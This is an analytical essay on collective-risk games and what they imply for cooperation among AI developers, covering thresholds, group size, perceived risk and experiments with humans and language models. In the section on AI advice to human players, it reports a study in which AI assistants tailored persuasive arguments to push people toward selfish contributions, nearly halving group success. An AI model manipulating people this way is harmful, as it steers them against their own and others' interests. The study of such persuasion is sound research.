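A small extension of the worked example supports the idea. Suppose only 10% of the population contributes, about half the tipping share, and each player has some chance of joining a group whose other members all behave as that player does. Otherwise, the group forms at random as before. Contributing then has the higher expected payoff if that chance is above about 14%, so a little sorting is enough to start cooperation.

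The argument works because groups of defectors suffer their own losses while groups of contributors avoid them. If the danger is a shared catastrophe, careful laboratories can't protect themselves by choosing careful partners. A voluntary agreement might still help in other ways, by spreading good practice or by bringing in enough developers to avert the disaster.

LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that combining many modest proposals may reduce their chances of success, because a researcher is at most as likely to follow every rule in a set as to follow the least popular one. That premise is true, but it doesn't settle whether a package does worse than separate proposals, since combining rules also combines their benefits.

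Suppose one rule costs 5% of the endowment and averts an expected loss of 50%, while another costs 15% and averts an expected loss of 30%. If the rules are proposed separately to groups of six with a threshold of three, compliance with the first can settle at 74%, while compliance with the second dies out because the rule costs too much for what it averts. As an all-or-nothing package, they cost 20% and avert an expected loss of 80%. Compliance with the package can settle at 58%, with a tipping share of 24%, compared with 12% for the first rule alone. Bundling therefore makes the first rule harder to establish and less widely followed, but it makes the second sustainable. A drafter who cared mainly about the second rule might reasonably choose the package. The case for modest proposals is stronger when the added rules cost a lot and avert little, or when people would accept the easy rules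 but reject the whole package.

### The UNESCO example

LaCroix and Mohseni illustrate their advice with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, which was then drafting a global recommendation on the ethics of AI. In their example, a member state cooperates by ratifying the text and defects by refusing. They advise keeping the burden of joining low and starting with a few modest goals, which UNESCO could strengthen later. They also suggest a common framework that leaves the details to each state, since UNESCO's membership is neither small nor decentralised.

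LaCroix and Mohseni expect the benefits of cooperating to grow once enough states have joined. But in their model, the benefits grow only up to a point, which is 40% contributing in the worked example.

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, was not a UNESCO member at the time. The text sets out ten principles and eleven areas for policy action, from data protection to health and the environment, rather than a short list of modest goals. But it leaves implementation to each state, much as LaCroix and Mohseni had advised.

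The unanimous adoption of the UNESCO recommendation provides little evidence for or against the model, although it may look like successful cooperation on a demanding text. UNESCO's General Conference adopts recommendations without ratification by states and then invites member states to apply them, so voting for the text required little of a government. In the model's terms, a state contributes only when it later takes on the burden of passing laws, paying for oversight or turning away profitable uses of AI.

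## How perceived risk affects contributions

In the collective-risk game, doubling the perceived risk has the same effect on behaviour as halving the cost of contributing, because the tipping share and the stable mixture depend only on the ratio $c/rm$. People in experiments also tend to contribute more when the risk is higher, but less reliably than the formula implies.

### A small chance of ruin

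The model's players are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average payoff, so they treat a 10% chance of losing everything like a certain loss of 10%. A company with 100 million dollars would keep 90 million on average in either case, and contributing 10 million breaks even only if it is certain to prevent the loss.

Economists often represent a stronger fear of ruin with logarithmic utility, and *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* does too. Under logarithmic utility, losing a given sum hurts more the less a person has. Losing 10% for certain counts as a loss of 0.105, while a 10% chance of losing 99% counts as 0.461, more than four times as much, although the expected loss in money is slightly smaller. A 10% chance of losing everything counts as infinitely bad. This is also a poor guide, because anyone who followed it would give up almost all they had to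 remove a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin.

Attitudes to risk are not the only problem in applying the model to human extinction. The magnitude $m$ is a fraction of the player's own endowment, so it cannot exceed 1, and one company's bankruptcy counts the same as the death of everyone on Earth. With $m = 1$, a company gains nothing on balance by paying 10 million to remove a 10% chance of extinction. If its owners thought extinction 20 times worse than losing the endowment, $m$ would in effect be 20 and $rm$ would be 2. Contributing would then benefit the company whenever the share of contributors was between about 8% and 80%. This higher value of $m$ would still reflect only what the owners care about, not the loss to everybody else.

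### Milinski's experiment

In the 2008 paper that named the game, Manfred Milinski and colleagues divided 180 students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If a group collected €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

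The fair share was €2 per round. If everyone paid it, the group reached exactly €120 and each student went home with €20. The table compares this with what a student could expect if nobody paid anything.

| Chance of losing savings | Groups that reached €120 | Mean group total | Earnings if all pay fairly | Expected earnings if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €118.2 | €20 | €4 |
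| 50% | 1 of 10 | €92.2 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €73.0 | €20 | €36 |

Contributions rose with the risk, as the theory predicts. But at 90% risk, where reaching the target was worth five times as much as contributing nothing, half the groups failed. The mean across all groups at this risk level was €118.2, so the five that failed must have averaged about €116 or less. Many of their members had paid most of a fair share and then faced a 90% chance of losing their remaining money.

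If each student pays only the fair share, the group reaches its target with nothing to spare, which helps to explain these failures. Suppose each student decided only once whether to pay €20, and the group needed all six payments. At 90% risk, a student would do better by paying only if each of the other five was at least 64% likely to pay. The real game was less strict because students could see what others had paid and make up a shortfall, but they still had to trust one another.

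At 10% risk, missing the target made financial sense for the groups. The students still contributed about €12 each, which reduced their expected earnings to about €25, compared with €36 if they had contributed nothing. Some may also have cared about the cause, because Milinski's team had promised to spend the collected money on a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

The students knew the exact risk and that €120 would remove it, while AI developers know neither how likely a catastrophe is nor how much safety work would prevent one. The experiment therefore shows that a group may fail to prevent a grave danger even when its members agree on the risk and on what would remove it. It cannot be used to estimate how often companies would succeed, because companies can negotiate, sign contracts and lobby for regulation.

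### Replications and remaining risk

Success rates at the same risk vary widely between experiments. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2018) repeated the 90%-risk version with visitors to a public fair in Barcelona, and all 24 groups reached the target. The players paid more than their fair share early on and stopped once the target was safe, whereas Milinski's successful groups had to catch up in the last rounds. In another laboratory experiment at 90% risk, seven of eleven groups succeeded.

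That laboratory experiment also included a version in which the risk fell steadily from 90% to zero as the group's total rose from €0 to €120. Groups contributed less than in the usual version, which had a sharp threshold. None reached €120, and the average total was about €87. Yet players took home more on average, €16.8 compared with €12.4, because a group that narrowly missed the target faced only a small risk instead of the full risk that applied below the sharp threshold.

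Established norms can also weaken the effect of risk on contributions. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* summarises a long-term experiment by Aron Szekely and colleagues, in which players developed norms about contributing over many rounds and, once those norms had settled, responded less to changes in the risk.

In all these games, success removes all risk, but no AI safety programme could guarantee that. If success leaves a risk $s$, a decisive contribution saves only $(r-s)m$ of the endowment, so a risk-neutral player has less reason to contribute. A 2017 experiment in Germany, with ten groups in each version, found no sign that a remaining risk discouraged players. Six groups reached the target when failure carried a 70% risk and success removed it. Eight did when failure still carried a 70% risk but success left a 20% risk, and nine did when the risks were 90% and 20%. These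 differences could be due to chance, although players facing a remaining risk contributed significantly more in the final round. This gives some reason to doubt that admitting the limits of a safety measure necessarily puts people off paying for it.

### Language models as players

In October 2026, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* replaced Milinski's six players with language models and kept the same endowment, target and number of rounds, so a fair share was again 20 units. Its main test used six copies of one model at a time and varied the risk from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, with ten games at each level.

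| Model | Games that reached the target | Average payment at zero risk | Main source of lost earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 20.9 | Paying when the risk was low |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 | Paying when the risk was low |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 0 | Paying when the risk was low |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 18.0 | Stopping in the last round |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 37.4 | Paying after the target was safe |

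Three of the models had high success rates, but four of the five contributed even at zero risk, when there was nothing to avert. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed nothing at zero risk but about the same at 10% as at 90%. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna could usually tell whether contributing or keeping the money had the higher expected payoff, but their play hardly changed.

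The prompt explained part of this. When the researchers told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing at zero risk. Under the same prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 7.7 units at 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%, the only clear rise from low contributions to a fair share. Claude and Gemini still contributed a fair share at 10% risk, which could reflect a strong aversion to ruin.

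The models responded more to their partners than to the risk, and one low contributor could make a group of fair sharers fail. Five copies of Gemini playing with one of Qwen reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, and the failures usually happened because Qwen withheld its last contribution. When the researchers simulated imitation in a population of six agents, it favoured Qwen, which tended to contribute less than its partners, as expected from the earlier argument about a population no larger than its group. In a population of 30, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

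These results matter most if developers or governments let AI agents negotiate or allocate resources for them. An agent that cooperates in every test may do so regardless of the risk, so the tests would not show whether it would respond to a growing danger. The study used one game, one model per company and mostly one prompt. It provides little evidence about how AI companies behave, because their managers answer to investors and regulators and do not play a game with a stated target.

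### AI advice to human players

*AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (June 2026) kept the risk at 80% and varied the advice that people received. Its 1,283 participants played five rounds in groups of about five. Each round, every player received ten tokens, and the group needed to contribute an average of six per player. In some groups, players chose an initial amount, chatted with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds, and then made their final choice. The assistant argued for contributing either more or less. In some versions, it also tailored its arguments to the player's answers to a questionnaire about dividing money between themselves and others.

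Groups without advice reached the target in 3.75 of the five rounds on average. Groups with a cooperative assistant reached it in about 4.2, although the benefit faded after the first round. A selfish assistant reduced the average to 2.5 rounds, or 2.0 when it tailored its arguments, and its effect lasted throughout the game. Because success depended on reaching a threshold, modest changes in behaviour had a large effect on it. The tailored selfish assistant reduced the average payment by only 14%, from 6.30 tokens to 5.41, but nearly halved the number of successful rounds.

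The experiment's design may partly explain why cooperative and selfish advice had different effects. Players without advice already contributed slightly more than the target required, so cooperative advice could help only a little. The selfish assistants also asked for bigger changes, typically two or three tokens less, while the cooperative ones asked for about one more. The experiment shows that persuasion can change how much strangers contribute when they are playing for up to 50 cents a round. It did not vary the risk or measure how likely players thought the disaster was, so it cannot show whether arguments about danger would change a developer's safety budget.

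### Disagreement about the risk

AI developers do not all expect the same danger. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* studies such differences in a simulated population of 200 agents that learn by trial and error. The agents play in groups of six, and a group succeeds if at least three members contribute 10% of what they have. If the group fails, each member may lose 70% of what it has left. Half the agents face a higher risk of this loss than the other half.

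With an average risk of 50%, fewer groups succeeded as the gap in risk between high-risk and low-risk agents widened. The low-risk agents cut their contributions by more than the high-risk agents raised theirs. The drop was steepest when half the population faced certain loss and the other half faced no risk. A gap of ten percentage points on either side of the average made little difference unless the average was low. Vicens and colleagues report a similar pattern among people. In an experiment by Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues, inequality in wealth and risk reduced cooperation, particularly when the rich players faced less risk.

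Disagreement need not be so harmful in a small group whose members know one another's views. Suppose three of the six companies put the expected loss at 90% and the other three put it at 5%. The sceptics will not contribute, because they would give up more than they saved even if their contribution were decisive. Each worried company then knows that the group cannot reach the threshold without it, so all three contributing is an equilibrium. If only two companies are worried, they cannot reach the threshold, and neither has reason to contribute, however frightened it is. The number of worried companies can therefore matter more than the average level of worry.

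*Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* separates differences in perceived risk from differences in actual exposure, which produce the same behaviour but call for different remedies. Better evidence could bring perceptions closer together, but it would not persuade a selfish actor who really is less exposed, and who might need payment or a contract instead. An extinction-level disaster would affect every developer, so disagreement about that risk comes mainly from perception. With smaller accidents, a company that could shift its losses onto customers or taxpayers might correctly see little danger to itself.

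### Paying to learn the risk

*Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*, from November 2026, gives each game a random risk between 0 and 100%, with every value equally likely. Some players always contribute and some never do. Adaptive players pay a fee to learn the risk and contribute only if it exceeds a fixed tolerance. They contribute in four out of five games when their tolerance is 20%, and in one out of five when it is 80%.

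When the fee was low, adaptive players increased cooperation at a tolerance of 20% and reduced it at 60% or 80%, compared with a population without them. At these higher tolerances, raising the fee increased cooperation because it drove out players who mostly used their knowledge to avoid contributing. Adaptive players spread most easily at a tolerance of about 50%, which was not the level at which they helped their groups most.

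Information also helps these players coordinate. Everyone who pays the fee in a group learns the same number, so three adaptive players with the same tolerance will all contribute in the same games. A trusted, shared assessment of AI risk might work in a similar way. But the model assumes that the fee buys the exact answer, and no test of an AI system can yet supply that. (Uncertainty about how many contributors a group needs is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

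### Whether warnings should exaggerate

If people underestimate a danger, they may contribute too little. LaCroix and Mohseni advise those who promote AI guidelines to describe accurately the consequences of ignoring them, and suggest that overstating the consequences may do less harm than understating them. The worked example supports this suggestion if companies believe what they hear and enough of them contribute at the start.

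| True expected loss | Loss the companies believe in | Share who contribute | Average payoff (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 63% | 86.7 |
| 50% | 25% | none | 50.0 |
| 25% | 25% | none | 75.0 |
| 25% | 50% | 63% | 90.2 |
| 5% | 5% | none | 95.0 |
| 5% | 50% | 63% | 93.0 |

If companies expect a loss of 25% when the true loss is 50%, the mistake costs each of them about 37 million on average. Expecting 50% when the true loss is 5% costs only 2 million, because companies that overestimate the loss can waste at most what they contribute. Expecting 50% when the true loss is 25% makes the companies better off, because their exaggerated fear offsets their temptation to free-ride. The model leaves out any harm to the public from needless precautions that delay useful products, which would make overestimation look worse.

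The effect of an exaggerated warning also depends on the false belief lasting. The model's players compare payoffs calculated from the perceived risk. If they copied whoever actually earned more, the warning would have no lasting effect on them. Such copying is especially misleading when catastrophes are rare, because defectors earn more in every year without one. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) argues that the inability to learn from experience is the best reason for taking precautions against rare catastrophes in advance. Rarity also makes warnings hard to check. Five years without a disaster have a probability of 59% if the yearly risk is 10%, and 90% if it is 2%, so they would do little to show which estimate was right.

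### Why listeners may ignore experts

*Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2021) shows how a warning can fail even when the expert giving it is honest and well-meaning. In the model, $N$ polluters each benefit from their own emissions, and everyone suffers from the total. Only the expert knows how severe the damage will be. The expert wants the best result for the whole group and can send the polluters a free message that they cannot verify, which economists call cheap talk.

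Suppose six polluters think any severity from 1 to 10 is equally likely, and an expert who knows the true severity can tell them either "mild" or "severe". Each polluter considers only the harm to itself, but the expert counts the harm to all six and so wants each polluter to act as if the severity were six times higher than it is. If "severe" could mean anything from 1 to 10, a polluter who heard it would expect a severity of 5.5. Even if the true severity were 1, the expert would want polluters to act as if it were 6, and so would rather say "severe". Limiting "severe" to severities of 2 or more doesn't help. The word would then suggest an average of 6, but an expert who knew the severity was 2 would want polluters to act as if it were 12. The polluters understand the expert's motive, so they learn nothing from either word.

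More generally, if $a$ is the mildest possible severity and $b$ the worst, Colo proves that no message can convey any information when

$$N \ge \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)$$

With six polluters, warnings fail whenever the worst case is at most 11 times as severe as the mildest. If damage rises no faster than the square of emissions, warnings fail with as few as two polluters. Colo and Pommey (2026), in *Communication Failure*, extend the argument to many other cost functions and beliefs. They find that large groups, small individual losses and limited uncertainty all make failure more likely.

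The collective-risk game has the same conflict of interest. A contribution reduces the expected loss of all six companies, but each company considers only its own. The average payoff would be highest if every company acted as though its expected loss were six times its true value. An expert who wants the group to do well therefore has a motive to exaggerate the risk, and companies that know this have a reason to discount the expert's warnings. If experts openly followed LaCroix and Mohseni's suggestion, they would confirm this suspicion, and companies might then discount accurate warnings too.

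Colo's result is less worrying for a handful of AI developers than for the public at large. A credible warning is possible, though not guaranteed, because there are few developers and plausible outcomes range from almost no harm to extinction, which makes the ratio $b/a$ enormous. Unverifiable messages may also work when the main problem is coordination. *The Strategic Manipulation of Asymmetric Climate Conflicts* (Park, 2016) models two countries choosing climate policies and finds that scientists can influence both governments by speaking publicly.

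Evidence that listeners can check would help more than a stronger warning. Colo and Pommey contrast their result with a model by Alejandro Caparrós and Razieh Vosooghi, in which a climate panel issues verifiable assessments and commits to its disclosure rules before it knows the findings. In that model, full disclosure is usually the best policy. The nearest equivalent for AI would be for testers to publish evidence of dangerous behaviour that rival developers can reproduce on their own systems, under disclosure rules set before the testers saw the results.

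## How group size affects cooperation

The larger the group, the less likely any one contribution is to be decisive. A danger great enough to sustain cooperation among six companies may therefore be too small to sustain it among 20. LaCroix and Mohseni describe the strength of this effect as perhaps their most surprising result, and they advise writers of AI guidelines to seek cooperation in small, decentralised groups. That advice helps much less with a worldwide catastrophe, because every developer then belongs to the same group.

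### Why decisive contributions become rarer

Suppose that half of each group must contribute and that contributing costs a fifth of the expected loss ($c/rm = 0.2$), as in the worked example with six companies. Contributing is then worthwhile only if the decisive probability exceeds 0.2. The table uses the same endowment of 100 million dollars and cost of 10 million.

| Group size | Required number | Highest decisive probability | Tipping share | Stable mixture | Groups that succeed in the mixture | Average payoff (millions) |
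|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.444 | 7.9% | 68.9% | 91% | 88.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.346 | 19.6% | 63.1% | 86% | 86.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.260 | 32.8% | 56.5% | 77% | 82.8 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.203 | 44.4% | 48.9% | 56% | 73.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.181 | none | none | none | 50.0 |

The stable mixture exists only in groups of up to 16. Twenty companies could sustain the mixture only if the expected loss were above about 55% of the endowment, compared with 29% for six companies.

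When each of the $N-1$ others contributes with a probability of about one half, the total typically strays from its average by about $\sqrt{N-1}/2$. A larger group therefore has more totals that are reasonably likely, and each of them, including the one that makes a player decisive, is less likely. When half the group must contribute, the highest decisive probability is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi(N-1)}} \approx \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{N-1}}$$

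For a group of 20, this approximation gives 0.183, close to the exact value of 0.181. Making a group four times larger roughly halves the probability. In a group of 100, a player can benefit from contributing only if the expected loss is more than about 12.5 times the cost of contributing.

All of this assumes that players don't know who else will contribute. If exactly half the members contribute and everyone knows who they are, each contributor is certain to be decisive, and the arrangement is an equilibrium at any group size as long as $rm$ exceeds $c$. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, cite an argument by Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal that only equilibria of this kind persist at every group size when the required number of contributors grows in proportion to the group. The odds in the table would not apply to twenty companies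 that could agree on which ten will contribute, though each company would prefer not to be one of the ten.

The effect is milder if the required number of contributors stays fixed as the group grows. Nöldeke and Peña prove that each extra member then lowers the share of contributors, the chance of success and the average payoff in the stable mixture. But if $c/rm$ is low enough, the mixture persists however large the group becomes. With three contributors required and $c/rm$ still 0.2, the chance of success falls from 86% in groups of six towards 64% in very large groups. With six required, the mixture exists only in groups of up to 22.

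### Testing the general claim

LaCroix and Mohseni explain their result by comparing two extremes. In a group of one, a researcher determines the outcome alone. In a very large group, one person's choice makes almost no difference, and every group contains nearly the same share of contributors as the whole population. Contributors and defectors then succeed equally often, but defectors keep what they would have contributed. The same reasoning lies behind the paradox of voting, in which a single vote is so unlikely to decide an election that casting it hardly seems worth the trouble.

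The argument is sound for very large groups, but for a group of one it holds only if $rm$ exceeds $c$. Even a researcher working alone would ignore a norm if they lost more by following it than they saved.

An appendix to the preprint includes a stronger proposition, that selection for cooperation always falls as groups grow, but this is false. When the required fraction is one half and 80% of the population contributes, the decisive probability is 0.096 in groups of four but 0.154 in groups of five. The model rounds half of five up to three, so a group of five needs three contributors while a group of four needs two. At this level of cooperation, most groups of four have more contributors than they need, and the other members of a player's group are more often exactly one short when the group has five. If $c/rm$ were 0.1, contributors would earn less than defectors in groups of four and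 more in groups of five.

The proof fails because it treats group size as continuous and differentiates only one of the terms that depend on it. It leaves out the binomial probabilities, which also change with $N$, and the rounding of the required number. Even the preprint's own expression, which omits the divisions described earlier, has exactly the same value for groups of four and five in this example, so it doesn't fall there either.

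The general tendency survives. If only even group sizes are compared, half the group is always a whole number, and going from $N$ to $N+2$ members multiplies the decisive probability by

$$4x(1-x)\,\frac{N+1}{N+2}$$

This is below 1 for every share of contributors, so the probability strictly declines. If odd group sizes are included, the probability still falls overall but rises at some steps. The exception matters mostly in small groups, where rounding can raise the required fraction from 50% to 60% or more. Small groups are also the most relevant to frontier AI.

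### Group size and communication in experiments

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups would be worse at providing collective goods, but the evidence from later experiments is mixed. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports that laboratory groups of up to 100 people provided a public good as well as small groups did, even though each person's contribution had almost no effect. People who contribute out of fairness or habit may not care much whether their own contribution changes the outcome.

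Group size mattered more in an experiment with a collective risk. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), Wang, Jusup and colleagues had 351 students in Kunming, China, play a game much like Milinski's original one in groups of three, seven or eleven. Players whose group missed the target had a 50% chance of losing what they had kept. In some groups, players could anonymously answer up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to succeed.

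| Group size | Success without communication | Success with communication |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | just over 50% | over 90% |
| 7 | over 30% | over 60% |
| 11 | about 10% | about 20% |

Each figure comes from only eight to eleven groups, and the difference in the bottom row is one group. But Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment in northern China and with volunteers from 33 nations, and found nearly the same success rates.

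The average payment per person did not differ significantly between group sizes, so part of the drop in success may be statistical. If people tend to pay slightly too little, a group of three will sometimes reach its target because one member is generous. The average payment varies less in a group of eleven, so it falls short more often.

Communication mostly helped groups that had fallen behind. Without it, the groups that failed tended to give up and finish far below the target. Groups that could communicate kept paying, and those that failed usually finished only slightly short. The players could not make binding promises, so a purely selfish player had little reason to trust what the others said. Ostrom's *Beyond Markets and States* describes a similar result in experiments on shared resources, where simply letting people talk reduced overuse.

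Repeated play gives small groups another advantage. Two players can sustain cooperation if each responds to the other's refusal to cooperate by refusing in turn. *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* explains that in groups of three or more, a player who stops contributing to punish a defector also hurts everyone who cooperated. Two governments could therefore use reciprocity more easily than a dozen companies could.

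### A catastrophe cannot be divided

LaCroix and Mohseni suggest seeking agreements within individual laboratories or professional organisations instead of starting with one universal set of principles. Researchers would see other groups succeed and copy them. This assumes that each group suffers only its own loss.

Suppose instead that 20 developers share one danger and at least ten must contribute to avert it, with $c/rm$ still at 0.2. Dividing them into five clubs of four, each with a target of two contributors, leaves the highest decisive probability at 0.181. Because the disaster is shared, a contribution still matters only if exactly nine of the other 19 developers contribute, whichever clubs they belong to. If each club faced a separate disaster, the highest decisive probability would rise to 0.444 and cooperation could last.

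If a catastrophe could start in any club that missed its target, dividing developers into clubs would make cooperation harder. A developer's contribution would then be decisive only if its own club were one contribution short of its target and all four other clubs had met theirs. The probability of that is at most about 0.139.

The same problem arises with climate change. Milinski and Marotzke (2022) point out in *Economic experiments support Ostrom’s polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* that the Netherlands gains nothing from reaching its target if Germany misses its own, because both countries face the same climate.

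### Local institutions for a global danger

Research on local institutions seems at first to favour small groups even for global problems. *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) models a population of 100 players in groups of four, where three must contribute for a group to escape disaster. Some contributors also pay a fee to an institution that fines defectors. An institution works only if a quarter of the players it covers pay the fee, which means 25 players for a global institution and one for a local institution.

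With local institutions, 56.6% of groups succeeded at a perceived risk of 20%, compared with 0.05% under a global institution. At a perceived risk of 50%, the figures were 97.6% and 95.3%, so the choice of institution made little difference once the risk was high enough to motivate people to contribute.

The global institution failed at low risk because, once fines had driven out the defectors, paying the fee looked like a waste and players copied the contributors who didn't pay. The institution then lost its funding and defection returned. Local institutions survived because some groups still had a paying member even when payers were rare in the population.

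Local enforcement also works better in later models. In *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons* (2021), local schemes outperformed global ones at every level of risk, and they worked better with rewards alone than with any mixture of rewards and fines. In *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance*, group members vote on whether their institution should reward or punish. This produced more cooperation than earlier designs, especially at low risk.

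In the model by Vasconcelos and colleagues, even the global institution oversees many groups that each face a separate disaster. The model's comparison of global and local institutions is therefore evidence about who should enforce contributions, but it doesn't show that local action can avert a loss that all the groups share.

Milinski and Marotzke tested that harder case with 396 students, in a nine-player version of Milinski's 90%-risk game with a target of €180. Some groups played undivided, while others split into three subgroups, each with a target of €60. In one version, members of a subgroup that reached its target received a bonus of €8 each, with smaller bonuses for coming close, even if the full group failed. These groups collected significantly more than the undivided ones. However, this version added both subgroups and bonuses, and the bonus alone may explain the improvement,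 since it works like a lower cost of contributing.

Sanctions between subgroups had no overall benefit. The students used them about nine times per game, and a subgroup paid more in the next round if both of the others had fined it. But each fine also hit members who had paid their fair share, and those members responded by paying less. A sanction against a country for the conduct of one of its AI companies could cause similar resentment among its more careful companies.

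### How small agreements could still help

One good reply on behalf of small groups is that only a few companies may be capable of building the most dangerous systems. If six of them matter, the group is already small enough to sustain cooperation in the worked example without being divided. (A later section covers whether more competitors also make a race more dangerous.) But a small group can still face other difficulties of a large problem. In *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, Jagers, Harring and colleagues (2019) list distance, delay and complexity as obstacles alongside the number of actors, and warn that representatives may pursue their own interests instead of those of the people they represent. All of these could apply to six companies negotiating over a worldwide danger.

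A local agreement can also change how much the other developers need to do. Suppose eight of the 20 developers sign a court-enforceable contract to contribute, and the other 12 know this. Only two more contributors are then needed, and the highest possible probability that an outsider's contribution is decisive rises from 0.181 to 0.386. In one equilibrium, each outsider contributes with a probability of 22%, and the group averts the catastrophe 78% of the time. Signatories then expect to keep about 79 million dollars each, compared with 50 million if nobody contributes. Outsiders expect to keep about 87 million each, so each developer would prefer that others sign the contract.

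An agreement that no court enforces could work more slowly, by building norms. Carattini et al. (2017) reviewed evidence of cooperation on climate change because free-riding was still the standard expectation there, although researchers widely accepted that small groups could sustain cooperation. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest establishing cooperation within several small groups before attempting agreements between them. For AI, early signatories could also develop cheaper ways to test systems, which would lower costs for developers who join later. These steps would not protect anyone from a shared catastrophe until enough developers contributed.

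Jagers and colleagues argue that voluntary cooperation becomes less likely as problems grow, and that large problems usually need help from a third party such as a state or a trade association. The reach of that party's authority may then be critical. *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions* (Bodnar and Salathé, 2012) models a game with no disaster threshold, in which players share a wide resource but can punish only those near them. Punishment failed when it reached too few of the players who shared the resource, but extending its reach slightly could abruptly make cooperation sustainable. A regulator with authority over most of the leading developers might therefore succeed where one with authority over slightly fewer would fail.

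## How the required number of contributors affects cooperation

In the worked example, three of the six companies must contribute to avert the accident, but other dangers might require anywhere from one to all six. The table varies this number and holds the other values fixed: contributing costs 10 million dollars, failure has an expected cost of 50 million dollars, and $c/rm$ is 0.2.

| Required number | Highest decisive probability | Tipping share | Stable share of contributors | Groups that succeed at that share | Average payoff (millions) |
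|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 27.5% | 86% | 90.0 |
| 2 | 0.410 | 4.9% | 45.6% | 84% | 87.6 |
| 3 | 0.346 | 19.6% | 63.1% | 86% | 86.7 |
| 4 | 0.346 | 36.9% | 80.4% | 91% | 87.2 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 54.4% | 95.1% | 97% | 88.9 |
| 6 | 1 | 72.5% | 100% | 100% | 90.0 |

Cooperation is easiest to sustain at the lowest and highest thresholds in the table, where a company can be certain that its contribution is decisive. At these thresholds, some cooperation can last whenever the expected loss exceeds the 10 million cost of contributing. With a threshold of three or four, the expected loss must exceed about 29 million.

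Cooperation is harder to start when more contributors are required. In groups of six, contributing spreads even if almost no one contributes at first, provided one contributor is enough. If all six must contribute, it spreads only once more than 72.5% of the population already contributes. In groups of 20 where everyone must contribute, that threshold rises to 92%.

Increasing the expected loss lowers the tipping share very slowly. For it to fall to one half, the expected loss would have to be 32 times the cost of contributing in groups of six, and more than 500,000 times in groups of 20. Requiring unanimity also makes cooperation vulnerable to accidents. If every company intends to contribute but each has a 5% chance of failing, all six succeed only 74% of the time, and all 20 only 36% of the time. If the group of six could tolerate one failure, it would succeed 97% of the time.

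### Do strict requirements help or hurt?

LaCroix and Mohseni find that cooperation is more likely to succeed when a smaller fraction of the group has to contribute. Santos and Pacheco's abstract seems to conflict with this, since it lists "stringent requirements" among the conditions that help small groups coordinate under high risk. However, the two papers measure success differently, and Santos and Pacheco's result also depends on group size and risk.

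LaCroix and Mohseni judge success by where the population spends most of its time, so a high tipping share counts heavily against a game. With their noise settings, a population of 100 in the worked example spends most of its time near the stable mixture if the threshold is four or lower. At a threshold of five or six, it mostly has few contributors, even though everyone would be better off in the cooperative state at those thresholds than in the stable mixture at a threshold of three.

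LaCroix and Mohseni describe this as a general pattern, but their appendix has no proof about the threshold. A stricter requirement makes contributing less attractive when contributors are rare, but more attractive when they are common. For example, when 80% of the population contributes, the probability that one player's contribution is decisive is 0.05 with a threshold of three, 0.20 with four and 0.41 with five.

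Santos and Pacheco find that raising the threshold in groups of six increases the stable share of contributors, but also the tipping share. Their remark about strict requirements refers to a different simulation, in which the threshold stays at two while the groups shrink from 48 players to four, raising the required fraction from 4% to 50%. Smaller groups also make each contribution more likely to be decisive, so the simulation can't show that strictness itself helped.

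The main measure, the share of the population that contributes, makes small groups look better than they are. Take a very large population in which any group with fewer than two contributors faces certain ruin, and contributing costs 10% of the endowment. The stable share of contributors is 80% in groups of four and 29% in groups of 12. But 97% of the smaller groups and 91% of the larger ones avoid ruin, and their average payoffs are 89 million and 88 million. The share is lower in the larger groups mainly because the two contributors they need are a smaller fraction of the group.

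In another simulation, Santos and Pacheco let groups of different sizes overlap in a network of 500 players, with an average group size of seven and a threshold of three. Well-connected players belong to large groups, where finding three contributors is easy. When these players contribute and do well, members of small groups copy them, which helps the small groups meet their stricter requirement. At high risk, the network mainly raised the stable share of contributors, and it slightly lowered the tipping share. The benefit was smaller when the threshold grew with group size. Like the other simulations, this one gives each group its own disaster, so it is less useful for understanding a shared catastrophe.

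Negotiators usually can't choose how many contributors are needed to prevent a disaster, but they can choose how many must sign an agreement before it takes effect. The six companies could sign a contract that binds them only if all six sign. A company that signs then contributes nothing unless all the others contribute too, so it no longer risks contributing in vain. This removes the main disadvantage of a unanimous threshold, but it also gives every company a veto, which one of them could use to demand better terms. If the contract takes effect with three signatures when six contributors are needed, it will not prevent the disaster.

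### Which threshold fits AI?

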